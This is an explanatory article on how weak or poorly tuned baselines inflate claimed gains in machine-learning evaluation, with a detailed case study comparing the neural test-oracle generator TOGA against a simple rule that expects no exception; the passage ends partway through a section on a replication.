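# Weak baselines in machine-learning evaluation

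## What a baseline is, and the testing terms the cases use

In machine learning, a baseline is a method that researchers run alongside a new method so that readers can compare their scores. A typical paper proposes a technique, tries it on a task and reports a score, such as the percentage of images it labels correctly or the number of software bugs it finds. That score means little without a comparison. Suppose a filter sorts 90 percent of a company's email correctly into spam and legitimate mail. If 90 of every 100 messages are legitimate, a program that marks everything "legitimate" scores just as well and catches no spam. A claim that a new method is better therefore depends on which methods it was compared with. All the baselines in one evaluation make up its baseline set.

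### Kinds of baseline

The program that marks every message legitimate is a trivial predictor, which gives a constant answer or follows a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. A trivial predictor can always answer with the most common category in the training data, or with the average if the task is to predict a quantity. Its score serves as the zero point for comparing models. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats that score as the worst that any predictive model should get.

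A simple baseline is a more demanding comparison. It is a well-understood method that takes little compute and has been set up carefully, such as a linear model, a short fixed rule, or a lookup that copies the answer of the most similar known example. Beating it is evidence that the new method's extra complexity improves results. Careful setup matters because an untuned linear model is easy to beat.

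Rule-based methods use hand-written rules, templates or search procedures and learn nothing from data. Practitioners often use these methods already, so a comparison with a new method can help them decide whether to switch. Neural methods, including language models, are built around a trained neural network. Researchers include an earlier neural method as a baseline to measure how much a new one improves on it.

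Many recent methods add machinery to an existing language model, such as elaborate prompts, search, or rounds of checking and repair, instead of training their own network. The key baseline for these methods is the plain model, which is the same language model with a short prompt and little else. It separates the effect of the added machinery from what the model could already do. The method and the baseline must have an equal budget, whether in money, time, tokens or number of attempts, since a system that queries the model fifty times has had fifty chances to be right.

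An ablation is a rerun of the new method with one component removed. If the score drops, the component contributed to the score in that design. Ablations are useful for understanding a system, but they don't replace comparisons with other methods, because a system can score worse without any one of its components and still score below a linear model when complete.

Papers often use only rule-based baselines or only neural ones. Readers then can't tell whether the new idea helped or any neural network of the day would have done as well, in the first case, or whether the task needed a neural network, in the second. Either omission can inflate a claim, even when every number in the paper is correct.

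### A unit test in two parts

Software testing is a good field for studying weak baselines because capable rule-based tools existed before the neural ones, and a computer can check many of the results by running the tests. A unit test is a short program that checks one small piece of a larger program. The Java test below checks a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first.

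```java
@Test
public void popRemovesTheOnlyItem() {
    Stack<Integer> stack = new Stack<>();
    stack.push(7);
    stack.pop();
    assertTrue(stack.isEmpty());
}
```

The first three lines of the body are the test prefix, which brings the program into a particular state. They create a stack, add the number 7 and remove it. The last line is the test oracle, the condition that should then hold. Here the test fails unless the stack is empty. An oracle can also be an expected error. Dinella, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *TOGA*, give the example of removing an item from an empty stack. A correct stack raises an exception, Java's signal for an error, and the test should fail if no exception is raised.

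Computers generate prefixes easily, since almost any legal sequence of calls will do. Oracles are much harder, because an oracle has to state what the developer meant the program to do, and a tool that reads only the code has direct evidence only of what the program does. Researchers call this the oracle problem. It goes away if a project has a formal specification or a second, trusted implementation to compare with, but *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic, 2026) notes that both are often missing.

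Automatic tools therefore use substitutes. A tool makes a regression oracle by running the prefix, recording the outcome and asserting that it should stay the same, so the test catches later changes in behavior. An implicit oracle is an expectation that needs no knowledge of the particular program, most commonly that the program should not crash.

Dinella and colleagues show how both go wrong on a single bug, an unfinished `pop` that does nothing. A tool with regression oracles runs the prefix above, finds one item still on the stack, and asserts that the stack should *not* be empty. That test passes now and will fail once `pop` is fixed. A tool that counts every exception as a bug misses this one when it calls `pop` on an empty stack, because the unfinished `pop` raises no exception. Once `pop` is correct, the same call does raise an exception, and the tool reports a bug where there is none.

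Some researchers have looked for the developer's intention in the documentation instead. The rule-based tool @tComment reads the comments that describe a method's inputs. If the words "null" and "not" occur within three words of each other, it generates a test that expects an error when the input is missing. Rules like this are precise, but they only work on comments that fit the pattern. Neural oracle generators such as TOGA try to overcome this limit by learning from large collections of tests that developers wrote.

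### Three ways to generate tests

EvoSuite, a tool for Java, is the standard example of search-based test generation. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) describes a process that imitates evolution. The tool starts with a population of test suites, each a set of test cases, and each test case is a sequence of method calls. It swaps test cases between suites and adds, deletes or changes individual statements, then favors the suites that come closest to exercising every branch of the code (a branch is one of the two ways an "if" can go). EvoSuite measures closeness numerically. If some code runs only when x equals 42, and a test sets x to 10, the distance is |42 − 10| = 32, so a test that sets x to 40 counts as an improvement even though it also misses. The search ends when the suite covers everything or the time runs out. The default limit is 60 seconds in the version described in *A Tutorial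 on Using and Extending the EvoSuite Search-Based Test Generator* (Fraser). EvoSuite then adds regression oracles, keeping those that detect small faults it plants in the code. Nothing in this process learns from data, so EvoSuite is a rule-based method, though a fairly sophisticated one.

Randoop, another rule-based tool for Java, builds random sequences of calls and reports those that crash or break general rules. Symbolic execution, also a rule-based approach, treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses an equation solver to find values that make the program follow a chosen path.

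Language models generate tests from text. *Test Wars* (Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella, 2025) describes three steps in the usual tool, which collects material for a prompt, sends the request, and uses feedback to improve the reply. The material is mostly code. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), each model received the method to test along with the constructor, fields and other methods of its class, and a parser then extracted the tests from the reply. Tools need feedback because replies are unreliable. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists tests that do not compile, that call functions which do not exist, and that assert the wrong thing. A tool can return the compiler's error messages to the model and request a repair. The model's advantage is its familiarity with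 how people write code. It can produce a valid internet address at once, where a search guided by coverage may need many trials, and it can sometimes infer a developer's intention from names and comments. The plain model is the model without the feedback and most of the collected context.

Fuzzing usually tests a whole program, starting from a few sample inputs, or seeds, that the user supplies. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes how the fuzzer picks a seed, distorts it at random and runs the program on the result. If the run reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the distorted input as a new seed. It repeats this loop millions of times. AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, has 32 kinds of distortion in its main stage, from flipping a single bit to deleting a block of data, and chains between 2 and 16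 of them for each input. The oracle is implicit, since the fuzzer reports inputs that make the program crash or hang. Fuzzers are therefore good at finding crashes but mostly miss wrong answers from programs that run normally. Ordinary fuzzers are also rule-based, although researchers have built versions in which a neural network guides the distortions. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) lists AFL++, its predecessor AFL, and libFuzzer as the usual non-neural competitors.

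### Measuring tests

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Fraser's tutorial calculates branch coverage for a small stack class with seven branch goals, which are the outcomes a full suite would have to reach. A test that adds one object and checks that the stack is not empty reaches three of them, so its branch coverage is 43 percent. Coverage is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether the tests check the program's results. Deleting a test's oracle while keeping all its calls leaves coverage unchanged.

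Mutation score closes part of that hole. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests. If some test now fails, the tests have detected (or "killed") that fault, and the mutation score is the share of planted faults that they detect. Suppose the stack class counts its items and treats the stack as empty when the count is zero or less. A planted fault might change this to "less than zero". The test in the code above would fail, since its stack has a count of exactly zero and should be empty, so the fault is detected. Without the final assertion the test would pass and the fault would survive. (Fuzzing papers also speak of mutations, but they mean changes to the input, while mutation testing changes the program.)

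Mutation score has a limitation when the code may already be faulty. The method needs tests that pass on the original program, because only then does a new failure point to the planted fault. As Zhao, Zhou and Cohen explain, a test that exposes a real bug fails on the original program, so the procedure excludes it. Coverage and mutation score are both used as substitutes for finding real bugs, and testing researchers have long disagreed about how good they are as substitutes.

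Defects4J allows a more direct measurement. It is a public collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) first released it in *Defects4J* with 357 bugs from five programs, when most testing research relied on artificial faults. Version 2.0, which several of the studies below use, has 835 bugs from 17 projects, and the Defects4J page now lists 854. Each bug comes with a buggy and a fixed version of the code. The maintainers removed unrelated changes from the fix, so the two versions differ only in the repair.

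That makes it possible to judge a generated test automatically, by running it on both versions. A test reveals the bug if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, follow Dinella and colleagues in naming all four outcomes:

| | Passes on the fixed version | Fails on the fixed version |
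|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the buggy version** | True positive: the test reveals the bug | False positive: a false alarm |
| **Passes on the buggy version** | True negative: the test checks behavior that was right all along | False negative: the oracle is wrong and agrees with the bug |

Precision is the share of failing tests that reveal a real bug, or true positives divided by all positives. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives. The two can give very different impressions of the same tool. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 tests, of which 900 correctly pass and 100 fail, and only one of the failures reveals a bug. The false positive rate is 99 out of 999, about 10 percent, but precision is 1 percent. Liu and colleagues argue for precision because developers look into failing tests and ignore passing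 ones, so precision reflects the work the tool creates for them. Papers also report the number of bugs found, which can be lower than the number of true positives because several tests may reveal the same bug.

Published counts of bugs found on Defects4J come from two kinds of experiment. A tool's count in one is no guide to its count in the other, so a reader should check which one a paper ran. In a regression experiment, researchers generate tests on the fixed version and run them on the buggy one, as if a developer had introduced the bug later. In the second kind, they look for a bug that is already in the code, so the tests have to reveal it without using the fixed version. EvoSuite's regression assertions can do well in the first kind, but in the second they record the faulty behavior as correct and miss the bug.

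Another problem is that Defects4J has been public since 2014, so language models' training data may include its bugs and their fixes. Abdullin and colleagues therefore used GitBug Java instead, a collection of bugs from 2023.

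## How a narrow set of baselines inflates a gain

A paper that introduces a new method usually makes one of three claims: that a new component improves results, that the whole method beats its competitors, or that neural methods are worth using on the task at all. Each claim needs its own baseline, and a comparison that supports one may provide no evidence about the other two.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

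Hal Daumé, a researcher in natural language processing, argued in 2014 that an evaluation exists to teach the reader something, so it should isolate whatever the authors want to teach. He traced the idea to a 2005 talk he gave at MIT about a new system. Regina Barzilay asked whether any of his baselines had access to the same information as the system, and none did. Daumé was claiming that his technique was good, but his audience could just as well have believed that the extra data produced the whole improvement. He fixed the baselines before he published the paper.

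The same reasoning gives a baseline for each claim:

| Claim | Baseline it needs | What the gap then measures |
|---|---|---|
| The new component helps | The same system without the component, with the same data, model and budget | The component's contribution |
| The method beats its rivals | The strongest current methods of any kind, each set up with care | The lead over the best alternative |
| Neural methods are worth using here | The best non-neural options, including a simple baseline and the tool that practitioners already run | The return on the extra cost and complexity |

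Ellington and colleagues draw similar lines when they assign ablations, state-of-the-art comparisons and simple baselines to separate jobs.

Daumé also disputed the common assumption that a method which improves on a strong baseline will improve on a weaker one by at least as much. His example was a much-admired machine translation paper, in which adding a neural network to a very good translation system raised its score on BLEU, the field's standard metric, by at least six points. Many groups then tried the idea on their own systems, and the gains Daumé had heard of were one or two points. He believed the original result. He explained the difference by saying that two systems can have similar scores but different weaknesses, and that the network happened to repair a serious weakness in the first system. So a gain is always specific to the two systems compared, even when the baseline is excellent.

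### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the task is to sort bug reports into categories, and the score is the percentage that a method sorts correctly. The trivial predictor puts every report into the most common category. The rule-based tool looks for keywords. The earlier neural method is a network from a few years ago, and the simple baseline is a carefully tuned linear model based on word counts. The plain model is a current language model with a short prompt, and the new method is the same model with several rounds of checking and revision added.

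| Method | Score | New method's lead | Lead as a share of the baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | 40 | 33 points | 83% |
| Rule-based tool | 52 | 21 points | 40% |
| Earlier neural method | 66 | 7 points | 11% |
| Simple baseline | 70 | 3 points | 4% |
| Plain model | 71 | 2 points | 3% |
| New method | 73 | | |

Researchers who compare the new method only with the keyword tool will report a gain of 21 points, or 40 percent. If they compare it only with the earlier network, they will report a gain of 7 points, or 11 percent. With the full set of baselines, the gain from checking and revision is 2 points.

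The new machinery contributed 2 of the 21 points. The earlier network had already gained 14 over the keywords, and replacing it with a current language model, which anybody could do with a short prompt, gained another 5. The 7-point gain over the earlier network consists of 5 points from the newer language model and 2 from the machinery.

The neural-only comparison also leaves out the linear model, which scores 70. The earlier network scores 66, so the field's previous neural method was worse than a model based on word counts. The best neural method scores 73, 3 points above a linear model that needs little compute. A reader who sees only 66 and 73 would conclude that neural methods are making good progress on a task that needs them. The neural-only comparison would also look the same if the keyword tool scored 80, above both networks.

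The 21-point gain would still matter to a team that uses the keyword tool today, but that team would get 18 of those points from the linear model.

Percentages can make a gain over a weak baseline look larger, because the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower baseline. A rise from 2 to 3 is a 50 percent improvement. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026), a paper on optimization in software engineering, calls such figures misleading when the baseline is unacceptably low, and recommends establishing absolute performance before reporting any relative gain.

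### Simple baseline strength

Ellington and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number. It gives the share of the new method's gain over a trivial predictor that a simple baseline also achieves:

simple baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (new method − trivial)

In the invented example this is (70 − 40) / (73 − 40) = 30/33, or 0.91, so the linear model achieves 91 percent of the new method's improvement over the trivial predictor. A value of 0 means that the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, 1 means that it matches the new method, and anything higher means that it beats the new method. The value is 0.36 for the keyword tool, 0.79 for the earlier network and 0.94 for the plain model. The formula also works when lower scores are better, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. Since the units cancel, it can put tasks with different metrics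 on one scale, and Ellington and colleagues used it that way on 36 published studies.

The ratio is unreliable when the new method barely beats the trivial predictor, because it divides by a very small number. If the trivial predictor scores 40 and the new method 42, a baseline at 41 has a strength of 0.5, and one point of noise moves it to 0 or 1. One of the 36 studies, on how well organic compounds dissolve, comes close to this. The trivial predictor's error is 1.10 and the neural method's is 0.95, so a change of 0.015 in the baseline's error shifts the ratio by 0.1. If the new method is worse than the trivial predictor, the ratio is meaningless. With scores of 40 for the trivial predictor, 39 for the new method and 38 for the baseline, the formula gives 2, which implies that the baseline is twice as good as the new method when it is the worst of the three. Ellington and colleagues therefore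 assume that the new method beats the trivial predictor.

A very weak trivial predictor causes the opposite problem. On a task with a thousand equally common categories, it scores 0.1 percent. A baseline at 95 percent then has a strength of 0.96 against a new method at 99 percent, although it makes five times as many mistakes. The ratio also depends on which predictor is treated as trivial. With the keyword tool in that role, the linear model's strength in the invented example would have been 18/21, or 0.86. It is best to print the raw scores beside the ratio.

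### Baselines that are present but weak

A paper can include every kind of baseline and still mislead, because a baseline's score depends on how well somebody set it up.

A clear recent case of poor tuning comes from physics. The Well is a 15-terabyte public collection of simulations used to train networks to predict how fluids and other physical systems evolve. Its creators published scores for four baseline networks, which they had tuned little or not at all and had stopped training after 12 hours. They presented the scores as examples, but later researchers treated them as serious benchmarks.

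Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, retrained one of the four designs. They tried tens of configurations for each task, kept the 12-hour limit per run, and gave the network one previous frame of the simulation, where the published baselines had received up to four. Its error was lower than that of both published networks of the same family on 15 of 17 tasks. The difference was slight on a few tasks, but 27-fold on one and more than 75-fold on another, which simulates a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one. On that task, all four published baselines had an error above 10, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. A new method with an error of 5 would have had less than half the error of the best published baseline, but five times the error of always predicting the average.

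Pincha and colleagues trained each chosen configuration only once, so some of the smaller gains may be noise. Their search also used much more computing than a single untuned run, because each attempt had its own 12 hours. But neither point explains a 75-fold difference. They tuned only their own design, so they do not claim that it is better than the others.

Readers often can't tell how much tuning a baseline received. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) covers neural methods that make predictions from linked database tables. Only one of the neural baselines in its comparison has a public tuning procedure. The developers of the others either did not disclose their tuning or did none. Even this careful benchmark had to compromise, allowing 30 trial configurations for a tree-based method that takes little compute but only 4 and 10 for two neural methods that need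 a GPU.

The other ways to weaken a baseline are just as ordinary:

- **Misconfiguration.** Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, points out that a linear classifier may do much better once somebody has transformed the data to remove skew. A researcher who skips that step has still run "the linear classifier", and the results table will look no different.
- **Age.** The earlier network in the invented example loses 5 points simply because it predates the current language model. Rerunning the old method's design on the new model would separate the two effects.
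- **Less information.** This was the flaw that Barzilay found in Daumé's talk. A related one, which Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur (2019), in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*, include in their list, is to train the rival on different data.
- **A smaller budget.** The new method gets more time, money or attempts than the baseline, sometimes without its authors noticing.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found that their own comparison had favored their program. Orcetra, which automatically chooses and tunes a model for a table of data, beat two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1 percent of 513 datasets. Each program had a nominal limit of 60 seconds, but Orcetra checked the clock only before it started to train each model. It used a median of 120 seconds, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Unlike the other two, it also used the test data to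 choose its best model. When Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and reran the comparison on some of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4 to 34.3 percent, and none of its remaining differences from either competitor was statistically significant.

### How tuning lifts a score

Tuning improves a method's results partly by finding settings that really are better and partly by luck. A baseline should be tuned as thoroughly as the method it is compared with, so that its good settings can be found too.

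Any measured score contains some noise, from the random starting point of training, the randomness in a language model's replies, or the particular test items. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good versions of a method and report the best score. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, that score will be on average 1.87 standard deviations above the versions' shared true score. The expected lift is 0.56 standard deviations with two versions, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. Most of the lift comes from the first few versions, so even modest tuning raises the reported score considerably, while a baseline run only once gets no expected lift.

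Choosing the best of 20 versions could account for the whole gain in the invented example. Suppose the checking and revision add nothing, so every version of the new method has the plain model's true score of 71. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 20 will score about 72.9, and the researchers will report 73.

Researchers can keep lucky selection from inflating a score by choosing the winning version on separate validation data and then scoring it once on the test data. A fair comparison also requires tuning the baseline, which otherwise lacks the real improvements that tuning finds.

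In practice the gain from luck is often smaller than 1.9 standard deviations, because the attempts are not independent. Different versions of a method face the same test items, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores without changing which version scores highest. Zhang and Zhao recorded the test score of every model that Orcetra tried, and found that choosing on the test data added at most 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard formula that assumes independent noise predicted. Of the 25-point fall in Orcetra's win rate, they attribute 4.8 points to this kind of selection and most of the rest to the extra computing time. Even a gain of a quarter of a point can change which method ranks first when their scores are close.

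The effect is larger in some work on prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tools to search for good prompts for 11 language models, on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. They then picked the best of the shortlisted prompts and reported its score on the same questions used to pick it. Averaged over models and budgets, this overstated performance by between 1.0 and 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the tool. This method correctly showed whether the tuned prompts beat the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases. Part of the overstatement is not luck, because they measured it against a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than that average. But a two-point gain from prompt tuning needs a check on fresh questions.

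### Why weak comparisons persist

Researchers have little reason to look hard for a better baseline, because improving it shrinks the gain they hope to publish. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) note that reviewers value technical novelty, and suspect that this leads authors to emphasize complicated models when the gain came from something simpler, such as tuning. They cite Melis and colleagues, who reexamined a series of published improvements in language modeling and found that they came from better tuning rather than the new network designs their inventors had credited. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best, so an old baseline is not necessarily a weak one.

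None of this requires dishonesty. People get the best results from the methods they know well, and the inventors of a method know it better than anyone. Hand therefore expects substantial bias in favor of new methods. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, a reply to Hand, says he tends to ignore the method that ranked first and look at the ranking of the others, assuming that the authors had less skill with those methods and less of a stake in them.

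Reviewers often complain about baselines. Daumé wrote that he could probably count on his fingers the submissions for which no reviewer had done so, and that the complaint had become a way to get any paper rejected. But reviewers see a results table, which would not have shown either of the faults in Orcetra. Ellington and colleagues point out that reviewers also rarely have the means to build their own baselines. They can ask for a missing method far more easily than they can discover that someone ran an included one badly.

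### Hand's "illusion of progress"

This concern long predates language models. Hand, a statistician who worked on credit scoring, argued in 2006 that much of the apparent progress in classification was an illusion. Neural networks and other sophisticated classifiers beat simple ones in published comparisons, but by small margins that might disappear in practice.

He took ten datasets at random from a collection of published results. For each one he compared the best published error rate he could find with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, and with that of the trivial predictor. Then he calculated the share of the best method's improvement over the trivial predictor that the linear method achieved, which is the same ratio as simple baseline strength. It ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 and exceeded 0.9 on seven of the ten datasets. Since he used the best of many published results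 for each dataset, the comparison if anything favored the sophisticated methods.

Hand's explanation was that modeling has diminishing returns. The first simple model captures the largest patterns, and later refinements pick up smaller ones, which are also the most likely to disappear when conditions change. He tested this on customers of a British bank who had taken out two-year loans. A decision tree predicted defaults better than the linear method at first, but its advantage faded by about the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until about then, because it had to wait two years to learn which loans in the training data went bad.

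In an earlier study, Holte had found that a rule using a single variable came close to a leading decision-tree program on many standard datasets. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) compares the accuracy of the trivial predictor, a one-level decision tree and a two-level one on 15 datasets. On most of them the second level adds less accuracy than the first, as Hand would predict, but on four it adds more. On one of those four, the first level raises accuracy by 6.7 points and the second by 15.0. Holte advised starting with the simplest rule and moving to a more complex one only if the simple one proves unacceptable.

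Friedman agreed with most of Hand's premises but rejected the conclusion. He compared the remaining errors in the same table. On more than half of the datasets, the linear method made at least 45 percent more errors than the best method. On one, it made nearly six times as many (8.3 percent against 1.4 percent), although Hand's ratio for that dataset is 0.91. His example was a program that reads postal codes. If it makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. Friedman had never seen a problem in which costs followed Hand's ratio.

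Stine (2006), in another reply, *Comment*, asked how anyone could call a small gain worthless without knowing what it was worth in money. He also showed that returns do not always diminish by constructing a case with four variables, each only weakly related to the outcome. The first explains 3 percent of the variation, two together explain 11 percent, three explain 24 percent, and all four explain all of it. A researcher who stopped at a simple model would leave nearly all of the variation unexplained.

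Their objection applies to the invented example. A gain of two points over the plain model looks tiny beside the claimed 21, but for a company that receives 100,000 bug reports a year, it means 2,000 fewer in the wrong queue. Whether that justifies several extra calls to a language model for each report depends on what the calls and the mistakes cost. Making that comparison requires knowing the real gain, which a good set of baselines shows.

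In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepted that small improvements can be valuable, as in medical screening. He thought that he and Friedman were both reading the table correctly, and that the better reading depends on the use. Counting errors may be right for postal codes, where the problem hardly changes from year to year. But where conditions shift, he would not put much trust even in a tenfold reduction in errors if it were only from 0.001 to 0.0001, because a slight change in the data could outweigh it.

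Later results support Friedman's view of boosting, which combines many small models, usually decision trees. He named it one of the major advances of the preceding decade. Zhang and Zhao note that boosted trees have since come to usually outperform neural networks on tabular data. They are now a standard baseline for new neural methods on such data.

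## Neural test oracles compared with a rule that expects no exception

Research on test oracles offers a clear case of a missing simple baseline. In 2022 Dinella and colleagues presented TOGA, a neural method that writes oracles for Java tests. In their evaluation it found almost three times as many real bugs as the next best method. A year later, two other teams independently showed that a rule that expects every test to run without an exception catches about two thirds of those bugs.

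### How TOGA chooses an oracle

TOGA receives a test prefix, the signature of the method under test (its name, inputs and output type) and any documentation for the method. It doesn't receive the method's code, so it can't copy a bug from the code into the oracle.

A classifier first predicts whether the prefix should raise an exception. It is a version of CodeBERT, a neural network trained on both program code and English text. Dinella and colleagues trained it further on more than 432,000 examples from developers' own tests. They removed the oracles and replaced the tests' names with numbers, because a name like `testThrowsException` would have revealed the answer. If the classifier predicts an exception, TOGA writes a test that fails unless one occurs.

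If the classifier predicts no exception, TOGA uses fixed rules to list candidate assertions based on the type of value that the prefix produces. For an object, the candidates are that it is null or not null, and for a boolean, that it is true or false. For a number or string, each candidate is that the value equals a constant, taken either from the eight most common values of that type in TOGA's training data or from the values in the prefix. These short lists cover many of the assertions that developers write, since 82 percent of the assertions in a large collection of developers' tests fit TOGA's templates, and more than 90 percent of the integers in them are one of ten common values.

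A second CodeBERT model then scores the candidates, and TOGA adds the highest-scoring one to the test. If the model's confidence is low, TOGA adds no assertion, so the test is just the prefix and fails only if the prefix raises an exception.

### The original comparison

Dinella and colleagues tested TOGA on the 835 bugs in Defects4J. They used EvoSuite to generate prefixes, kept the ones that could expose a bug given the right oracle, and counted the bugs that each method found:

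| Method | Type | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| TOGA | Neural | 57 |
| Randoop | Rule-based | 20 |
| Seq2seq, a network that writes assertions token by token | Neural | 6 |
| JDoctor, which derives oracles from documentation | Rule-based | 1 |
| AthenaTest, which writes whole tests | Neural | 0 |

Perfect oracles on the same EvoSuite prefixes would have found 120 bugs, so TOGA could not have found the other 715 with any oracle.

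This baseline set includes both neural and rule-based methods but not the simplest alternative, a rule that expects no exception. TOGA found 39 of its 57 bugs because the buggy program raised an exception that the test did not expect. JUnit, the standard framework for Java tests, fails any test that ends that way, even if the test has no written oracle.

Perfect oracles would have found 45 bugs through unexpected exceptions. A rule that treats every exception as a failure would also have found those 45, because it is right whenever the correct program raises no exception. TOGA found 39, so it did slightly worse than the rule on this type of bug. Dinella and colleagues took this result as evidence that a neural classifier is more flexible than the fixed rules in a tool like Randoop, which found only 20. But Randoop builds its own prefixes, so it may have found fewer bugs because its prefixes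 reached fewer. Comparing the oracles alone requires running both on the same prefixes.

The paper compared the classifier with a trivial predictor, but a weak one. On held-out developer tests, TOGA predicted whether to expect an exception with 86 percent accuracy, against 76 percent for a weighted coin that guessed "exception" about as often as exceptions occurred in the training data. The coin's "exception" guesses were right 15 percent of the time, so about 15 percent of the tests expected an exception. Always answering "no exception" would therefore have scored about 85 percent, leaving TOGA an advantage of about one percentage point instead of ten. The classifier had still learned something, since it identified 30 percent of the expected exceptions and the constant answer would identify none.

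### Adding the missing rule

Liu and colleagues named the missing rule NoException and ran it alongside TOGA. NoException runs the test prefix without adding assertions and reports a failure if an exception ends the test.

They made the experiment resemble real bug-hunting more closely than the original. EvoSuite spent three minutes on the buggy version of each program, and both methods received every prefix it produced, including the many that reached no bug. They removed duplicate tests, used the trained TOGA model that its creators had released, and repeated the experiment ten times because EvoSuite's search is random. These are the averages:

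| | NoException | TOGA | TOGA's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 44.4 | 64.4 | 20.0 |
| Tests that reveal a bug | 73.5 | 110.7 | 37.2 |
| False alarms | 9,415.9 | 29,099.4 | 19,683.5 |
| Precision | 0.77% | 0.38% | 0.19% |

Liu and colleagues summarize the result in two ways. On average, both methods found 39.7 of the same bugs, which is 61 percent of the 64.4 that TOGA found. NoException also found 4.7 bugs that TOGA missed, for a total of 44.4, or 68.9 percent of TOGA's total. The 68.9 percent figure is the same as simple baseline strength if an oracle that never fails counts as the trivial predictor.

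As the last column of the table shows, TOGA produced about 37 more bug-revealing tests than the NoException rule, but also about 19,700 more false alarms. A developer who checked failing tests in random order would need to look at about 130 from NoException for each one that revealed a bug, and about 260 from TOGA. Among TOGA's additional failures, about one in 530 revealed a bug.

Assertions caused 58 percent of TOGA's false alarms. When Liu and colleagues divided the results by type of oracle, tests that expected no exception found 39.7 bugs at 0.92 percent precision, tests that expected an exception found 10.3 at 0.39 percent, and tests with an assertion found 18.2 at 0.16 percent. (Some bugs appear in more than one group.) The tests that expected no exception were more precise than NoException, whose precision was 0.77 percent, probably because TOGA's classifier recognizes some of the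 exceptions that a correct program should raise. The neural network therefore seems to have some value as a filter on the rule.

All these precision figures are low, and precision in practice may be even lower, because Liu and colleagues generated tests only for the classes that developers later changed to fix each bug. A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't know which classes those are, and would also have to check alarms from the rest of the program.

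### What TOGA can do that the rule can't

Like any implicit oracle, the rule misses bugs that never cause an exception. In one Defects4J bug, a data structure still reports that it holds one item after the program removes its only item. TOGA correctly predicted a count of 0, so the test failed. In another, a function that converts text to numbers accepts the invalid input `0XT`. TOGA correctly predicted an exception, and the test failed because none occurred. NoException would pass both buggy programs. TOGA's 20 extra bugs are very useful if a team can find them without reading 29,000 false alarms.

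Liu and colleagues therefore added a ranking step, so that developers could check the most promising failures first. They had noticed that tests which reveal bugs are rare and tend to raise exceptions or call methods that seldom appear in other tests. The ranking uses eleven such features and an Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm for detecting outliers, to put the most unusual failures first. The table shows how many bugs a developer would find by checking a fixed number of failing tests for each bug in the benchmark.

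| Tests checked | NoException, random order | TOGA, random order | NoException, ranked | TOGA, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.81 | 9.89 | 13.74 | 15.19 |
| 3 | 22.91 | 20.85 | 26.38 | 29.59 |
| 5 | 27.76 | 27.61 | 30.07 | 36.31 |
| 10 | 35.93 | 39.09 | 37.52 | 45.30 |

When the developer checks tests in random order, the rule does better than TOGA at one or three tests, the two nearly tie at five, and TOGA does better at ten. With ranking, TOGA does better at every cut-off. This is the best evidence in TOGA's favor, and it comes from the paper that identified the missing baseline.

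Two details weaken this result a little. Liu and colleagues chose the ranking's features after inspecting which tests had found bugs on Defects4J, then measured the ranking on the same benchmark, so it might do less well on new bugs. Also, when a developer checks only one test, TOGA's no-exception oracles alone find 15.62 bugs, slightly more than all its oracles together. Adding the assertions and expected exceptions starts to increase the number of bugs found at the third test, and by the tenth it raises the total from 34.94 to 45.30.

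Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evaluation unrelated to baselines. Dinella and colleagues had generated the prefixes on the fixed version of each program, which doesn't exist when someone is looking for the bug. EvoSuite tries to exercise every branch, including any that the fix added, so its prefixes can contain hints about where the bug was. TOGA found 104.2 bugs with prefixes from the fixed versions and 64.4 with prefixes from the buggy ones.

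### A replication on 25 projects

Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, reached the same conclusion about the missing rule in a different way. They reran TOGA on the original prefixes, found the same 57 bugs, and identified which part of the test caught each one. Expected exceptions caught 5 and assertions caught 14. Running the prefix was enough to catch the other 38.

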